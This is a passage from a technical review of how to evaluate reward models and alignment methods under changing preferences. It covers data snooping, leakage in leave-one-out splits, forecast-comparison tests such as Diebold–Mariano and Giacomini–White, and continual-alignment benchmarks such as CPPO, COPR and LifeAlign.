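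White applied this to daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He compared 3,654 models, one for every choice of three indicators from a list of 29, with a benchmark that was just a constant. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when White treated it as the only model tested, which some readers might have called borderline. After he accounted for the search across all the models, the p-value was 0.367.

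The correction can be much larger. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tested 7,846 rules for buying and selling shares. On S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned 9.4% a year. Its p-value was 0.042 on its own but 0.908 after the correction. On the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, the best rule remained significant after the correction. They also warn that researchers who test only a few rules may still be snooping. Investors remember rules that did well and forget the rest, so a well-known rule has already been selected using the same data. Default settings taken from earlier papers on a benchmark can also have been selected this way.

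When preferences change, the riskiest setting is usually how much of the past to use. Oracle tuning means choosing it with knowledge of the test period or of when preferences changed. Suppose a method multiplies a comparison's weight by γ for each month of age. In the example with a break after month 16, a test from the end of month 18 gives 70% for any γ below about 0.71 and 30% for any γ above it. A test from the end of month 21 gives 70% for any γ below about 0.88. An engineer who settles on 0.7 after seeing the results gets 70% at both dates, but she would have had little reason to choose it from the data up to month 18.

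In the earlier test, picking the three-month window in hindsight would have raised the windowed method's average over the four origins from 53% to 63%. The pooled method has no such setting. Oracle tuning therefore favours methods with more settings, and it can rank them above simpler ones that are just as good.

Sullivan and colleagues measured a similar gap on real data. Over 100 years of the Dow Jones index, the trading rule that turned out best earned 17.2% a year. A trader who each day followed whichever rule had done best so far would have earned 14.9%. An evaluator can report both kinds of score and clearly mark the hindsight score as a ceiling.

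Tuning a method only on data from before each origin keeps out most future information, but people can still redesign the method after every disappointing test. To guard against this, an evaluator needs either a final period that nobody scores until the design is fixed or a count of everything tried. White's procedure makes the count easier to share. To add a new model, a second research group needs V, the resampled maxima, the random dates and the benchmark, but not the results of every earlier model.

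White's proof assumes that the distribution of the data is stable over time, which is not true when preferences change. White expected that the method could be extended to moderate change, and *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews later versions. But resampling cannot make up for having too few breaks, or abrupt changes, in the data. If the test period contains only one break, the new samples repeat it and cannot show how the alignment method being tested would handle the next one.

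### Other people's later choices

Recommender systems learn what people like from records of what they watched, bought or rated. A common test, called leave-one-out, holds back each user's last choice and trains on everything else. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found this test or a close variant in 77.3% of 75 recent papers on systems that predict a user's next choice. The split looks safe because each user's test item comes after that user's training items.

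Leave-one-out lets future information into the test because users stop at different dates. Suppose Ana made her last choice in 2015, Ben was active from 2014 to 2018, and Carla joined in 2017. Ana and Ben liked some of the same films, and so did Ben and Carla. The system infers that Ana resembles Carla, and uses Carla's choices from 2017 onwards to predict what Ana chose in 2015. It may even recommend a film that did not exist in 2015. *SplitLight* reports that leave-one-out makes the training and test periods overlap almost completely, and that most test items in the datasets it examined have leakage.

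Ji and colleagues used this split in the comparison of four recommenders (BPR, NeuMF, SASRec and LightGCN) described earlier. They used ten years of data from each of MovieLens-25M, Yelp, Amazon music reviews and Amazon electronics reviews. The test items were the last choices of users who stopped in year 5. Ji and colleagues first trained the models on data through year 5, then added one year at a time up to year 10. They measured hit rate, the share of cases in which the item the user chose was among the model's top 20.

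Adding future data changed the hit rate by −38.1% to +65.6% relative to the run without it. Both extremes came from NeuMF, one on electronics data and the other on music data. One reason later data can lower the hit rate is that a model recommends items that were not yet available. In one run on the music data, such items made up 12% of SASRec's recommendations.

On MovieLens, BPR ranked second without future data and last with all of it, while LightGCN rose from last to second and SASRec stayed first. LightGCN stayed first on Yelp, but the winner changed on both Amazon datasets as more future data was added. Some of these changes may be noise, since the music test had only 829 users and each score was an average of three runs. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however. In a separate check, Ji and colleagues repeated each run seven times with fixed settings, and the recommendations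 differed more between runs with and without future data than between repeats of the same run.

Leave-one-out also weakens the simplest baseline, which recommends whatever is popular. In *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, Sun (2023) points out that researchers usually count popularity over the whole training set, which may span ten years and include choices made after the test date. Real bestseller lists cover the past week or month. Sun cites an earlier study in which a more realistic definition of popularity improved the baseline by at least 70% on MovieLens. A new model that beats the usual baseline may therefore lose to a list of current bestsellers.

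Gusak and colleagues report more reassuring results. They trained three neural recommenders with about a hundred settings each on eight datasets, and compared several splits with the one they considered closest to real use. That split has one cut-off date for everyone, and the model predicts each later choice in turn from all of that user's earlier ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank everything in the same order. Leave-one-out scored 0.71. Tests that used the same cut-off date but needed less computation scored 0.83 when the model predicted only each user's last choice, and 0.91 when it predicted one chosen at random. When they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the realistic test. It may therefore be adequate for picking the strongest of a few models, but it is less reliable for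 choosing settings.

A shared cut-off date is not enough either. Two of the dated tests agreed less with the realistic test than leave-one-out did. Predicting the first choice after the cut-off scored 0.62, apparently because that choice often follows a long break in the user's activity. Predicting all later choices at once scored 0.43, because it is a different task. The cut-off can also leave a test period that is far too long. In MovieLens-1M, an older film dataset with most of its activity near the start, the last 10% of the ratings cover 76% of the time span.

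Ji and colleagues propose a single timeline for all users. The evaluator sorts all interactions by date and feeds them to the model in that order. At each test item, the model predicts from what it has learned so far and from the items available at that moment. This requires a model that can learn continuously, which many recommenders cannot do. Sun suggests dividing the timeline into windows, such as months, and updating the model once per window. Sun's basic version still lets a model train on other choices from the window under test, so some leakage remains unless training stops at the end of the previous window. Sun also lets models train on different amounts of recent history, which is fair as long as each amount is chosen using past data.

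Researchers have started to check their results this way. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used leave-one-out for its main experiments because it was still the most common choice, then repeated the comparison with a shared cut-off date. Its simple method scored best on five of six datasets with the cut-off date, in line with the main results.

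Future information can leak in the same way into a reward model trained on many people's comparisons. Suppose that, in the example with a break after month 16, an evaluator holds back each rater's last comparison. If a rater stopped in month 18, the training data include six more months of other raters preferring the concise answer, which makes the held-back comparison easier to predict. The prediction becomes harder for a rater who stopped in month 10, because the data include eight months of a preference that nobody had yet in month 10. The total effect therefore depends on when raters left. Using one cut-off date for all raters removes this dependence.

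### Which routes can change a ranking

Leakage that raises every method's score equally overstates how good the methods are, but it doesn't change which one scores highest. Scoring all methods against later labels comes closest to this. The other routes of leakage help some methods more than others, so they can reverse a ranking.

| Route | Symptom | Remedy | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
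| Later labels in the training data | A method seems to foresee a break | Keep dated labels, and train on those available at the origin | Can reverse it, in favour of methods that rely most on relabelled records |
| Later labels or a newer judge in the test data | All scores move when the judge changes | Report scores under both the original and the later labels | Usually small, unless one method trained on the same judge's labels |
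| Only records that lasted to the end | Preferences look unusually stable | Select by what was known at the origin, and keep dropouts | Can hide or reverse the lead of methods that adapt |
| Oracle tuning and repeated search | The advantage disappears in a new period | Tune before each origin, count attempts, and hold back a final period | Can reverse it, in favour of methods with more settings |
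| Other people's later choices | Training and test dates overlap | Use one cut-off date for everyone | Can reverse it in either direction |

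## Comparing two methods when their ranking changes over time

Suppose an evaluator gives two methods, A and B, only the information available at each of 12 monthly origins and scores them on the following month. A's reward accuracy is 1 point below B's in each of the first eight test months and 6 points above it in each of the last four. Over the year, A leads by an average of 1.33 points. That average may reflect a real advantage or a lucky year, and it doesn't show that the leader changed in month 9. Economists have worked on such comparisons since the mid-1990s, because the ranking of their forecasting methods also changes as the economy changes.

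### The average difference and its standard error

The standard test comes from a 1995 paper by Diebold and Mariano. For each month t, the evaluator computes the loss difference d_t, here B's error rate minus A's, so a positive value favours A. The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate on average, E(d_t) = 0. The statistic divides the mean difference over n months by its standard error:

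DM = d̄ / √(ω̂² / n).

If the null hypothesis holds and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The difficult part is ω², the long-run variance. The ordinary variance would do if every month were a fresh draw. But neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent month would. The long-run variance accounts for this by adding the covariances between months. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, give the usual estimate:

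ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − k/q) γ̂ₖ, summed over k = 1, …, q − 1.

Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the loss differences, and γ̂ₖ is the covariance between differences k months apart. The factors (1 − k/q), called Bartlett weights, give less influence to covariances between months that are further apart. Statisticians call the resulting standard error autocorrelation-robust.

In the example, γ̂₀ is 10.89, γ̂₁ is 7.71 and γ̂₂ is 4.54. Treating the months as independent gives a standard error of √(10.89/12) = 0.95 and a t-statistic of about 1.40. With two lags (q = 3), the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and ω̂² rises to 24.20, which gives a standard error of 1.42 and a t-statistic of about 0.94. The t-statistic would be 1.07 with one lag and 0.88 with three, so no reasonable choice makes A's lead significant. The ratio of the two variances gives an effective sample size of 12 × 10.89/24.20 = 5.4, meaning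 that the 12 months carry about as much information on the average difference as 5.4 independent months.

Collecting more prompts from the same 12 months does not help. Suppose each month has 5,000 comparisons, and A and B disagree on 20% of them. An engineer who treats all 60,000 comparisons as independent gets a standard error of 0.18 points and a t-statistic of 7.3. Her result shows that A would probably still lead on new prompts from those months, but not that it would lead in another year, because all the prompts in a month share that month's preferences. With unlimited prompts, the evaluator would know each monthly difference exactly but still have only 12 of them, which give a t-statistic of 0.94.

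Overlapping test periods make neighbouring results even more alike. If the evaluator moved the origin by one month but tested on the next three, successive tests would share two months of data. She would then need at least two lags, even if preferences were stable. In short series, estimates of the long-run variance can also be very inaccurate. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports that standard versions of the test often produce negative variance estimates for forecasts several steps ahead. Bartlett weights prevent negative estimates, but an estimate from 12 months of data would still be imprecise.

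The usual justification for the Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that the loss differences have a stable mean and variance. A change of leader violates this assumption. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) describes a case where one method leads in the first half of the test period and the other leads by the same amount in the second half. The expected average loss difference is then zero, so the test has no power to detect either lead, however large.

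### Comparing models or whole procedures

Diebold and Mariano took the forecasts as given. This suits a comparison of two released reward models whose weights no longer change. In a rolling-origin test, however, the evaluator retrains the methods, and each trained model contains some estimation error. West (1996) stated the null hypothesis for the parameters θ* that each model would reach with unlimited training data:

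E[L_B(θ_B*) − L_A(θ_A*)] = 0,

where L is the loss on a test date. Because trained models only approximate θ*, West's standard error includes a term for estimation error. The term becomes negligible if the test period is very short relative to the training data. Rossi and Inoue mention a second case, in which the evaluator trains and scores the models with the same loss function.

West's theory assumes stationary data. It also fails when one model is a special case of the other. For example, a Bradley–Terry model that ignores dates is a special case of one that uses them. If the simpler model is correct, both make identical predictions at θ*, so the loss difference is always zero and has no variance to divide by. Later researchers derived separate critical values for such nested models, but these depend on the details of each comparison.

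Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, avoided both problems by comparing the procedures that produce the forecasts. A procedure includes the model, the way of estimating it and the length of its training window. The null hypothesis therefore concerns the losses of the models as trained. A correct model with many parameters can forecast worse than a cruder one that needs less data, and the test counts this against the correct model. This is presumably also how a developer choosing what to run next month would judge the two models.

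Their theory allows the distribution of the data to change over time, as long as the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time. It also requires the training window to have a fixed maximum length, so that estimation error never disappears. The theory therefore covers the windowed method from the earlier examples but not the pooled one.

### Predicting which method will do better

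An unconditional comparison concerns which procedure was better on average. Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional one, which concerns whether anything known at the origin predicts which procedure will do better next. The null hypothesis is

E(d_{t+1} | F_t) = 0 for every t,

where F_t is the information available at date t. This is stricter than equal averages. Two methods that take turns leading may be equal over the year, but if the turns are predictable, an evaluator can do better by switching between them.

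To test this, the evaluator chooses a few variables h_t that might predict the next difference, such as a constant and the latest difference, d_t. If the null hypothesis holds, the products Z_{t+1} = h_t d_{t+1} average zero apart from chance. The test statistic is

W = n Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄,

where Z̄ is the average product and Ω̂ is the average of ZZ′. For two variables, the 5% critical value is 5.99. The result depends on the choice of variables. Leaving out the one that matters can hide a predictable difference, and adding irrelevant ones weakens the test.

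In the 12-month example, 11 months have a preceding difference to serve as a predictor. W is 3.02 (p = 0.22). Giacomini and White also give a simpler version of the test, based on regressing d_{t+1} on h_t. It yields 7.88 (p = 0.02), but it assumes that the expected squared difference is the same at every date. In the example this value jumps from 1 to 36, so the significant result is not trustworthy. Eleven months are also too few for either version. In Giacomini and White's simulations, which used 368 months of data, the test detected correlations of 0.15 to 0.2 between successive differences more than half the time.

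If the test rejects, the same regression can guide the choice of method. In the example, the predicted lead for A is 0.75 + 0.875 × d_t. A rule that chooses the method predicted to lead picks whichever method led the month before, and it is wrong only in month 9. But an evaluator could not have estimated those coefficients at the end of month 8, when B had led every month so far. Any score for the rule should use coefficients estimated before each choice.

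In a larger application, Giacomini and White used 146 monthly US economic series to compare three ways of forecasting from many predictors. A Bayesian method that shrinks coefficients towards simple values seemed best for measures of real activity. For price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a forecast based on the index's own past values.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the conditional null hypothesis cannot be true when both models are re-estimated on a rolling window, and that for many common kinds of data it fails even without estimation. If so, rejecting the hypothesis may show only that it could never have been true. This objection is less serious if the evaluator uses the regression to look for a useful switching rule and checks that rule on later data.

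### Following the difference through time

A variable that predicts the change of leader may not exist, or the evaluator may not have recorded it. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, a draft of work they published in 2010, instead tracked the loss difference through time. Their fluctuation test computes a scaled average in each stretch of m neighbouring test dates:

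F_t = (1 / (σ̂ √m)) × Σ d_j, summed over the m dates around t.

Here σ̂² is the long-run variance. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero at every date, and the evaluator rejects it if any F_t crosses a boundary. Because she examines many stretches, the boundary is farther from zero than 1.96. The theory assumes that m is a fixed share of the test period and that the long-run variance settles at one value.

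With m = 4 in the 12-month example, F_t is −0.41 in the early stretches and reaches 2.44 in the last one. An evaluator who looked only at the last four months would compare 2.44 with 1.96 and declare A better. The boundary for stretches covering a third of the test period is about 3, so the fluctuation test does not reject.

Giacomini and Rossi designed a second test for a single abrupt reversal. It adds two quantities, one for the overall lead and one for a change in the lead after month t:

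LM₁ = n d̄² / ω̂²

LM₂(t) = [S_t − (t/n) S_n]² / [ω̂² n (t/n)(1 − t/n)],

where S_t is the sum of the differences up to month t. The evaluator computes LM₂ for every month in the middle 70% of the test period and keeps the largest value. In the example, LM₁ is 0.88, the square of the t-statistic of 0.94. LM₂ peaks at 5.40 after month 8, which correctly dates the reversal. The total is 6.28, and the 5% critical value is 9.83.

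Neither test detects the reversal, though it looks obvious in the scores, partly because the reversal itself inflates the estimated variance. If the leads were 10 and 60 points instead of 1 and 6, every statistic would be the same. An evaluator could estimate the variance separately before and after month 8, but the example has no variation within those periods, and real data with four months on one side would give a very rough estimate. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend applying general-purpose tests for structural change to the mean of the loss differences.

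Averaging over a long stretch can also hide short reversals in the ranking. Demetrescu and colleagues therefore use stretches whose share of the test period shrinks as the data grow. This also makes estimation error negligible, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the models were trained, which would be useful for proprietary reward models. They applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey, and found that the professionals typically beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions, which are short, and did about as well as those forecasts in calmer times. But each stretch must still contain many dates, so 12 months of data are not enough. Demetrescu and colleagues also warn that the original fluctuation test can reject too often or too rarely if the variance of the loss differences changes over time, and they offer a corrected version.

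### Evidence from economic forecasts

Averages have hidden such changes in practice. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews this literature and recommends local measures of performance rather than averages. In one of its examples, on the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, a model based on interest rates had a mean squared error of 0.0249, against 0.0245 for persistence. Tests of the average found no significant difference between them, but the fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate model had been better in the mid-1980s and not afterwards.

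Opposite errors can also cancel in the record of a single forecaster. Rossi examined inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test found no evidence of bias in either, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.80. When Rossi repeated the test in successive stretches, she rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased for both.

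Rossi also shows that a break in a model's parameters does not necessarily change the difference in accuracy between two forecasts. The difference can also change while the parameters stay constant, for instance when a predictor becomes more variable. In the earlier four-origin example, the break after month 16 at first reduced the accuracy of all three methods by the same amount, so the differences between them stayed at zero. An evaluator who finds that preferences changed therefore still has to check whether the ranking changed.

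The way researchers prepare the data can also create a reversal. Giacomini and Rossi compared a theory-based model of the European economy with two purely statistical ones, using data up to 2004. When they removed a trend estimated from the whole sample, the theory-based model seemed to become much better than the others in the early 1990s. When they instead estimated the trend separately within each stretch of data, that late advantage disappeared, and one of the statistical models did better at most dates. An evaluator who scales reward scores by their average over all months could create a similar false reversal.

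A developer may also want to keep checking the ranking after release. Testing every month against ±1.96 would eventually produce a false alarm. Giacomini and Rossi derived a boundary for repeated testing that widens with time. At the 5% level, it is √(2.80² + ln(t/T)), where T is the number of dates in the original comparison and t is the total number so far. The boundary is 2.80 at the start and 2.92 once the number of dates has doubled.

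### One break is one observation

Suppose the ranking reversed because preferences changed abruptly after month 8. The last four months all favour A, but they count as only one piece of evidence that A handles abrupt changes better, because all four results follow from the same change. If preferences had changed in another direction, or at a time when A's training data were less suitable, all four months might have favoured B. Testing for another year under the new preferences would give a better estimate of A's lead under those preferences, but no further evidence about how well A handles abrupt changes.

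If each break favours either A or B, and the two methods handle breaks equally well, A will come out ahead after any given break half the time. Five breaks that all favour A give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so it takes at least six to get below 0.05 (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). Few preference datasets are likely to contain six clear breaks.

Breaks on different topics or in different groups of users can add evidence, but only if they have separate causes. If a new product changes what everyone expects of a chatbot, that counts as one break, however many groups the evaluator tracks. She can simulate as many breaks as she likes, but her conclusions then depend on whether they resemble real ones.

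Evaluators often report results separately for each regime, which is a sensible way to show a reversal. This becomes misleading when they use the methods' scores to set the boundaries between regimes, because evaluators who search for the date at which the ranking changes most will find an apparent reversal even in random variation.

Giacomini and Rossi give a 5% critical value for LM₂ of 3.84 if the evaluator fixes the break date in advance, and 8.85 if she searches for it. The value of 5.40 in the example therefore has a p-value of 0.02 if she chose month 8 beforehand. If she found month 8 by looking at the scores, the p-value is above 0.10, because 5.40 is below the 10% critical value for a searched date, 7.17.

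The safest approach is to set the boundaries between periods before scoring any method, using outside events such as a change of rubric. An evaluator can also look for breaks in the preference data, for example with the method of Li, Wang and Rinaldo described earlier. That method uses data from both sides of a break, so she can use the dates it finds to group the results but must not use them to choose settings for the methods being compared. If she picked a boundary after seeing the scores, she can use the critical values for a break at an unknown date or wait for new data.

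### When the result depends on the training window

The length of the training window can decide which method wins. Rossi and Inoue list studies of exchange rates that used windows of 93 to 216 monthly observations, and most of these studies reported results for only one length. Trying several lengths and reporting the best is data snooping, but a researcher who tries a single arbitrary length may miss a real difference. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report that searching for the best place to split the data into training and test periods can more than quadruple a false-positive rate of 5%.

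Rossi and Inoue's solution is to compute the test for every window length R in a range, for which they recommend 15% to 85% of the sample. They then summarise the results by either the largest or the average absolute value of DM(R). The largest is the value a researcher would report after searching for the best result. Each summary has its own critical values, which account for the search across window lengths. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero for every R, and for models that are not nested the theory assumes stationary data under that hypothesis. In their application to exchange rates, evidence for economic models over persistence became much stronger once they allowed for many window lengths. In several cases the improvement appeared with short windows, which is plausible if the relationships were unstable.

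Giacomini and White treat the window as part of the method, whereas Rossi and Inoue treat it as a nuisance to remove. Either approach can be right, depending on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who will retrain on the latest three months needs to know how that exact procedure performs, while a researcher who claims that date-aware reward models beat date-blind ones should show that the result does not depend on a favorable choice of window.

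### More than two methods

With ten methods there are 45 pairs, and some pair will probably differ significantly by chance. White's test, described earlier, handles many methods but needs one of them as a benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, removed that requirement. Their procedure returns a set of methods that the data cannot separate from the best:

1. Start with all the methods. The null hypothesis is that every pair has the same expected loss.
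2. For each method, subtract the average loss of the whole set from its own and divide by the standard error. Keep the largest result.
3. Resample the test dates in blocks of neighbours to find how large that result would be by chance.
4. If the null hypothesis fails, drop the method with the largest result and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In large samples, the final set contains the best method with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. When the data are uninformative, many methods stay in the set, so a weak test does not produce a false winner. In the 12-month example, both A and B would stay in the set.

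"Best" here means the lowest expected loss over the whole test period, and the theory assumes stationary loss differences. After a reversal, the set may therefore include methods that did well only in the old regime, or leave out the one that suits the new one. Computing a separate set for each regime would address this only if every regime contains enough dates.

### Should anyone hold data back to compare models?

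Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected to how researchers had come to use the original test. It was meant for comparing forecasts, but most later work used it to compare models, by holding back data the researcher already had and pretending to forecast it. Diebold argued that full-sample methods are simpler and more convincing for comparing models, and that splitting the data wastes part of it. He also disputed the common belief that holding data back is the best protection against overfitting, but accepted that it is useful for learning how methods performed in particular historical episodes. The journal published the article with five comments and a rejoinder.

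In one of the comments, Hansen and Timmermann defended held-back data as a protection against searching through many models. Extra parameters, even useless ones, always improve the fit to the training data, but they tend to make predictions on new data worse. In a simulation with 50 observations, Hansen and Timmermann compared the true model, which used no predictors, with the best of the models built from useless predictors. With 25 predictors to choose from, the best model beat the true one by a "significant" margin more than 70% of the time on the training data. On new data, a researcher needed to search through 4,845 four-predictor models to have even a 5% chance of such a result.

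Hansen and Timmermann agreed with part of the criticism. Out-of-sample tests have little power to show whether an extra parameter is truly zero, and a researcher can still cheat by choosing the split. The protection also weakens if the test compensates larger models for their complexity, as some later versions do. They recommended reporting results on both the training and the held-back data, since a model that does well only on the held-back data may have been lucky. They considered out-of-sample tests especially useful when models are unstable, because these tests can show when a method works and when it fails.

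For preference data, the choice between in-sample and out-of-sample tests depends on the aim. A researcher who wants to know whether rewards depend on the date can fit one model that ignores the date and one that includes it to all the comparisons, then check whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra parameters. Holding back months of data would only make a real change harder to detect. A developer who wants to know which method to train next month needs the out-of-sample test, because a model that correctly includes the date may still predict badly when it has only a few weeks of data on the new preferences.

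## Lifelong alignment as a sequence of tasks, 2023 to 2025

A developer who trains a model on new preferences also needs to know whether it has kept the behaviour it learned earlier. Researchers in continual learning had long studied this problem in other kinds of models, and from 2023 some applied their methods to alignment. They align a model to one preference dataset after another and score it after each stage on every dataset used so far. Their main concern is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. Retraining on all the data would usually prevent it, but this is expensive, and the developer may no longer have access to the old data.

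The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguished two reasons for aligning a model again. Society's values may shift, and the model must then unlearn outdated notions, or a developer may want to add a new value, such as helpfulness, to a model that already follows an older one, such as safety. Wu and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet explored unlearning in preference learning, and that continual alignment had no dedicated benchmarks. The benchmarks that followed mostly test the addition of new values.

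### Scoring what a model learns and forgets

Let a(k, j) be the score on task j after training stage k. Suppose a developer aligns a model first to helpfulness, then to harmlessness and then to good summaries, with these scores out of 100:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 70 | | |
| After stage 2 | 74 | 80 | |
| After stage 3 | 64 | 74 | 75 |

Researchers summarise such a table of N tasks with three main measures:

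- **Average final performance** is the mean of the last row, (64 + 74 + 75) / 3 = 71.
- **Backward transfer** is the average of a(N, j) − a(j, j) over the earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after the model learned it. Here it is ((64 − 70) + (74 − 80)) / 2 = −6, so later training did harm.
- **Forgetting** compares the final score with the best earlier one, so it is the average of max a(k, j) − a(N, j), with the maximum taken over the stages before the last. Here it is ((74 − 64) + (80 − 74)) / 2 = 8. It exceeds 6 because the second stage had raised helpfulness to 74 before the third lowered it.

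Some papers also average each row and then take the mean over all stages, which gives 72.7 in the example. The term "average performance" refers to the last row in *Beyond Static Models* but to the mean over all stages in the LifeAlign study described below.

### CPPO and COPR

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gave the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of why models need to keep learning, because policies and public opinion changed from one phase to the next. Its experiment used human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, split by subject into two tasks. The first task covered posts about relationships, and the second covered posts on 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking. The experiment did not include any change in policies or public opinion over time.

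CPPO adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a model in small steps. The model writes summaries and a reward model scores them. CPPO gives each summary a learning weight, which sets how much the model learns from it, and a retention weight, which sets how strongly the model keeps its previous behaviour. If the model was likely to write a summary and it scored well, both weights rise. If a likely summary scored badly, the learning weight rises and the retention weight falls, so the model can stop writing it.

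The derivation assumes that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old prompts. This is plausible when the second dataset covers different subjects from the first, but it rules out cases where people's preferences about the original subjects change.

The reward model showed some forgetting after it trained on the other subjects. Its accuracy on relationship posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%, or to 72.0% when a penalty protected its important parameters. Zhang and colleagues scored the final summaries with a larger reward model trained on all the judgments. CPPO scored 3.21, compared with 2.67 for PPO retrained on both datasets and 2.50 for PPO trained on one after the other. CPPO's summaries of relationship posts improved after the second stage. But because the scoring model had trained on both datasets at once, it applied a single standard to both stages.

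COPR, which first appeared as *COPR* (2023), avoids reinforcement learning. It starts from the same formula for the best policy as DPO. At stage t, the target is the previous model reweighted by the new reward:

π*_t(y|x) ∝ π_{t−1}(y|x) exp(r_t(x, y) / β).

The model learns to match this target on the new data. It also has to stay close to the earlier targets on a small sample of old data, with a penalty that grows if it drifts too far. The aim is one model that is close to every target so far. No model can achieve this if two targets strongly favour opposite answers to the same prompt.

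*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on two benchmarks. The first has three tasks: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and completing film reviews positively. On these tasks, COPR's average final performance was 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a backward transfer of −0.019. DPO with some replayed old examples averaged 0.758, with a backward transfer of −0.024, and retraining on all the data averaged 0.786. The second benchmark divides 18 subject areas into three groups, chosen so that a model trained on one group does badly on the others. Both benchmarks therefore vary the kind of request, as the Reddit split did.

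### LifeAlign's six datasets

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argued in *LifeAlign* that so few tasks could not capture real shifts in values. They arranged six datasets in a sequence and assigned each to one of four aspects of alignment. The years below are the publication years of the works they cite.

| Stage | Dataset | Aspect | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capybara-Preferences | Following instructions | 2024 |
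| 2 | HC3 | Human preferences | 2023 |
| 3 | HH-RLHF, harmless part | Values | 2022 |
| 4 | HH-RLHF, helpful part | Human preferences | 2022 |
| 5 | Safe-RLHF | Values | 2023 |
| 6 | TruthfulQA | Factual accuracy | 2022 |

At each stage, the open language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained first on example answers and then on preferences. LifeAlign changes the preference training by multiplying the DPO loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. LifeAlign also stores a fifth of each task's data, up to a fixed limit, and mixes it into later stages.

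After each stage, LifeAlign also edits the update to the model's weights. It discards the smallest components, keeping 90% of the update's total squared size. It then halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates and adds the edited update to the model.

The scores measure written answers, so they are not reward accuracies. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. For the third score, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rates each answer against the reference. The table gives the mean of the three scores for LifeAlign and some of the methods Li and colleagues compared it with.

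| Method | Average final performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 22.3 | −13.4 |
| L2P (trains only short added prompts) | 18.8 | +1.9 |
| CPPO | 25.9 | −8.4 |
| Replay of old examples | 32.2 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign | 37.7 | +0.9 |
| A separate model for each task | 36.9 | |
| Joint training on all six tasks | 38.0 | |

L2P had the best backward transfer but the worst final performance, because it learned little and so had little to forget. Backward transfer therefore needs to be reported with the final score.

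LifeAlign's lead also depends on the model it starts from. On the DeepSeek ratings, it beat replay by 8.3 points with Qwen, but by only 0.7 with Mistral-7B and 3.5 with Llama-3.1-8B. Replay, the simplest remedy for forgetting, may be nearly as good with some models.

### Dates, task orders and tuning

LifeAlign's first stage uses its newest dataset, and its last stage uses one of the oldest. COPR's three main tasks are in reverse chronological order, from a 2022 dataset to film reviews published in 2011. A stage in these tests is a position in a training schedule, which the evaluator can rearrange freely.

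Li and colleagues checked whether their results held when the task order changed. They tested LifeAlign, replay and CPPO on the original order, its reverse and one random order, out of 720 possible orders. LifeAlign stayed ahead in all three. In the reverse order, its backward transfer on the DeepSeek ratings was +0.5, against −3.4 for replay and −5.6 for CPPO. Three orders is a small sample, since order can have a large effect. In a text classification comparison in *Beyond Static Models*, simple sequential training averaged 34% with one task order and 56% with another.

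Testing a method on several task orders is good practice if the tasks could arrive in any order. But historical changes in preferences happened in only one order, and shuffling them would remove the trend a forecaster wants to predict. ProgressGym, a 2024 benchmark whose stages are centuries, keeps the historical order and includes lifelong training among its baselines.

Li and colleagues tuned LifeAlign by choosing the settings that gave the best results across the benchmark, which were to keep 90% of the update and halve the overlap. A developer at stage 2 could not have done this, because the data from stages 3 to 6 would not have been available. The competing methods did not receive this oracle tuning and used settings from their original papers or common practice. The two tuned settings belong to the weight-editing step, which accounts for most of LifeAlign's gain. Without that step,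 the average DeepSeek rating fell from 57.4 to 51.8. The study does not separate the benefit of the step from the benefit of tuning it on the benchmark.

### Joint training as an upper bound

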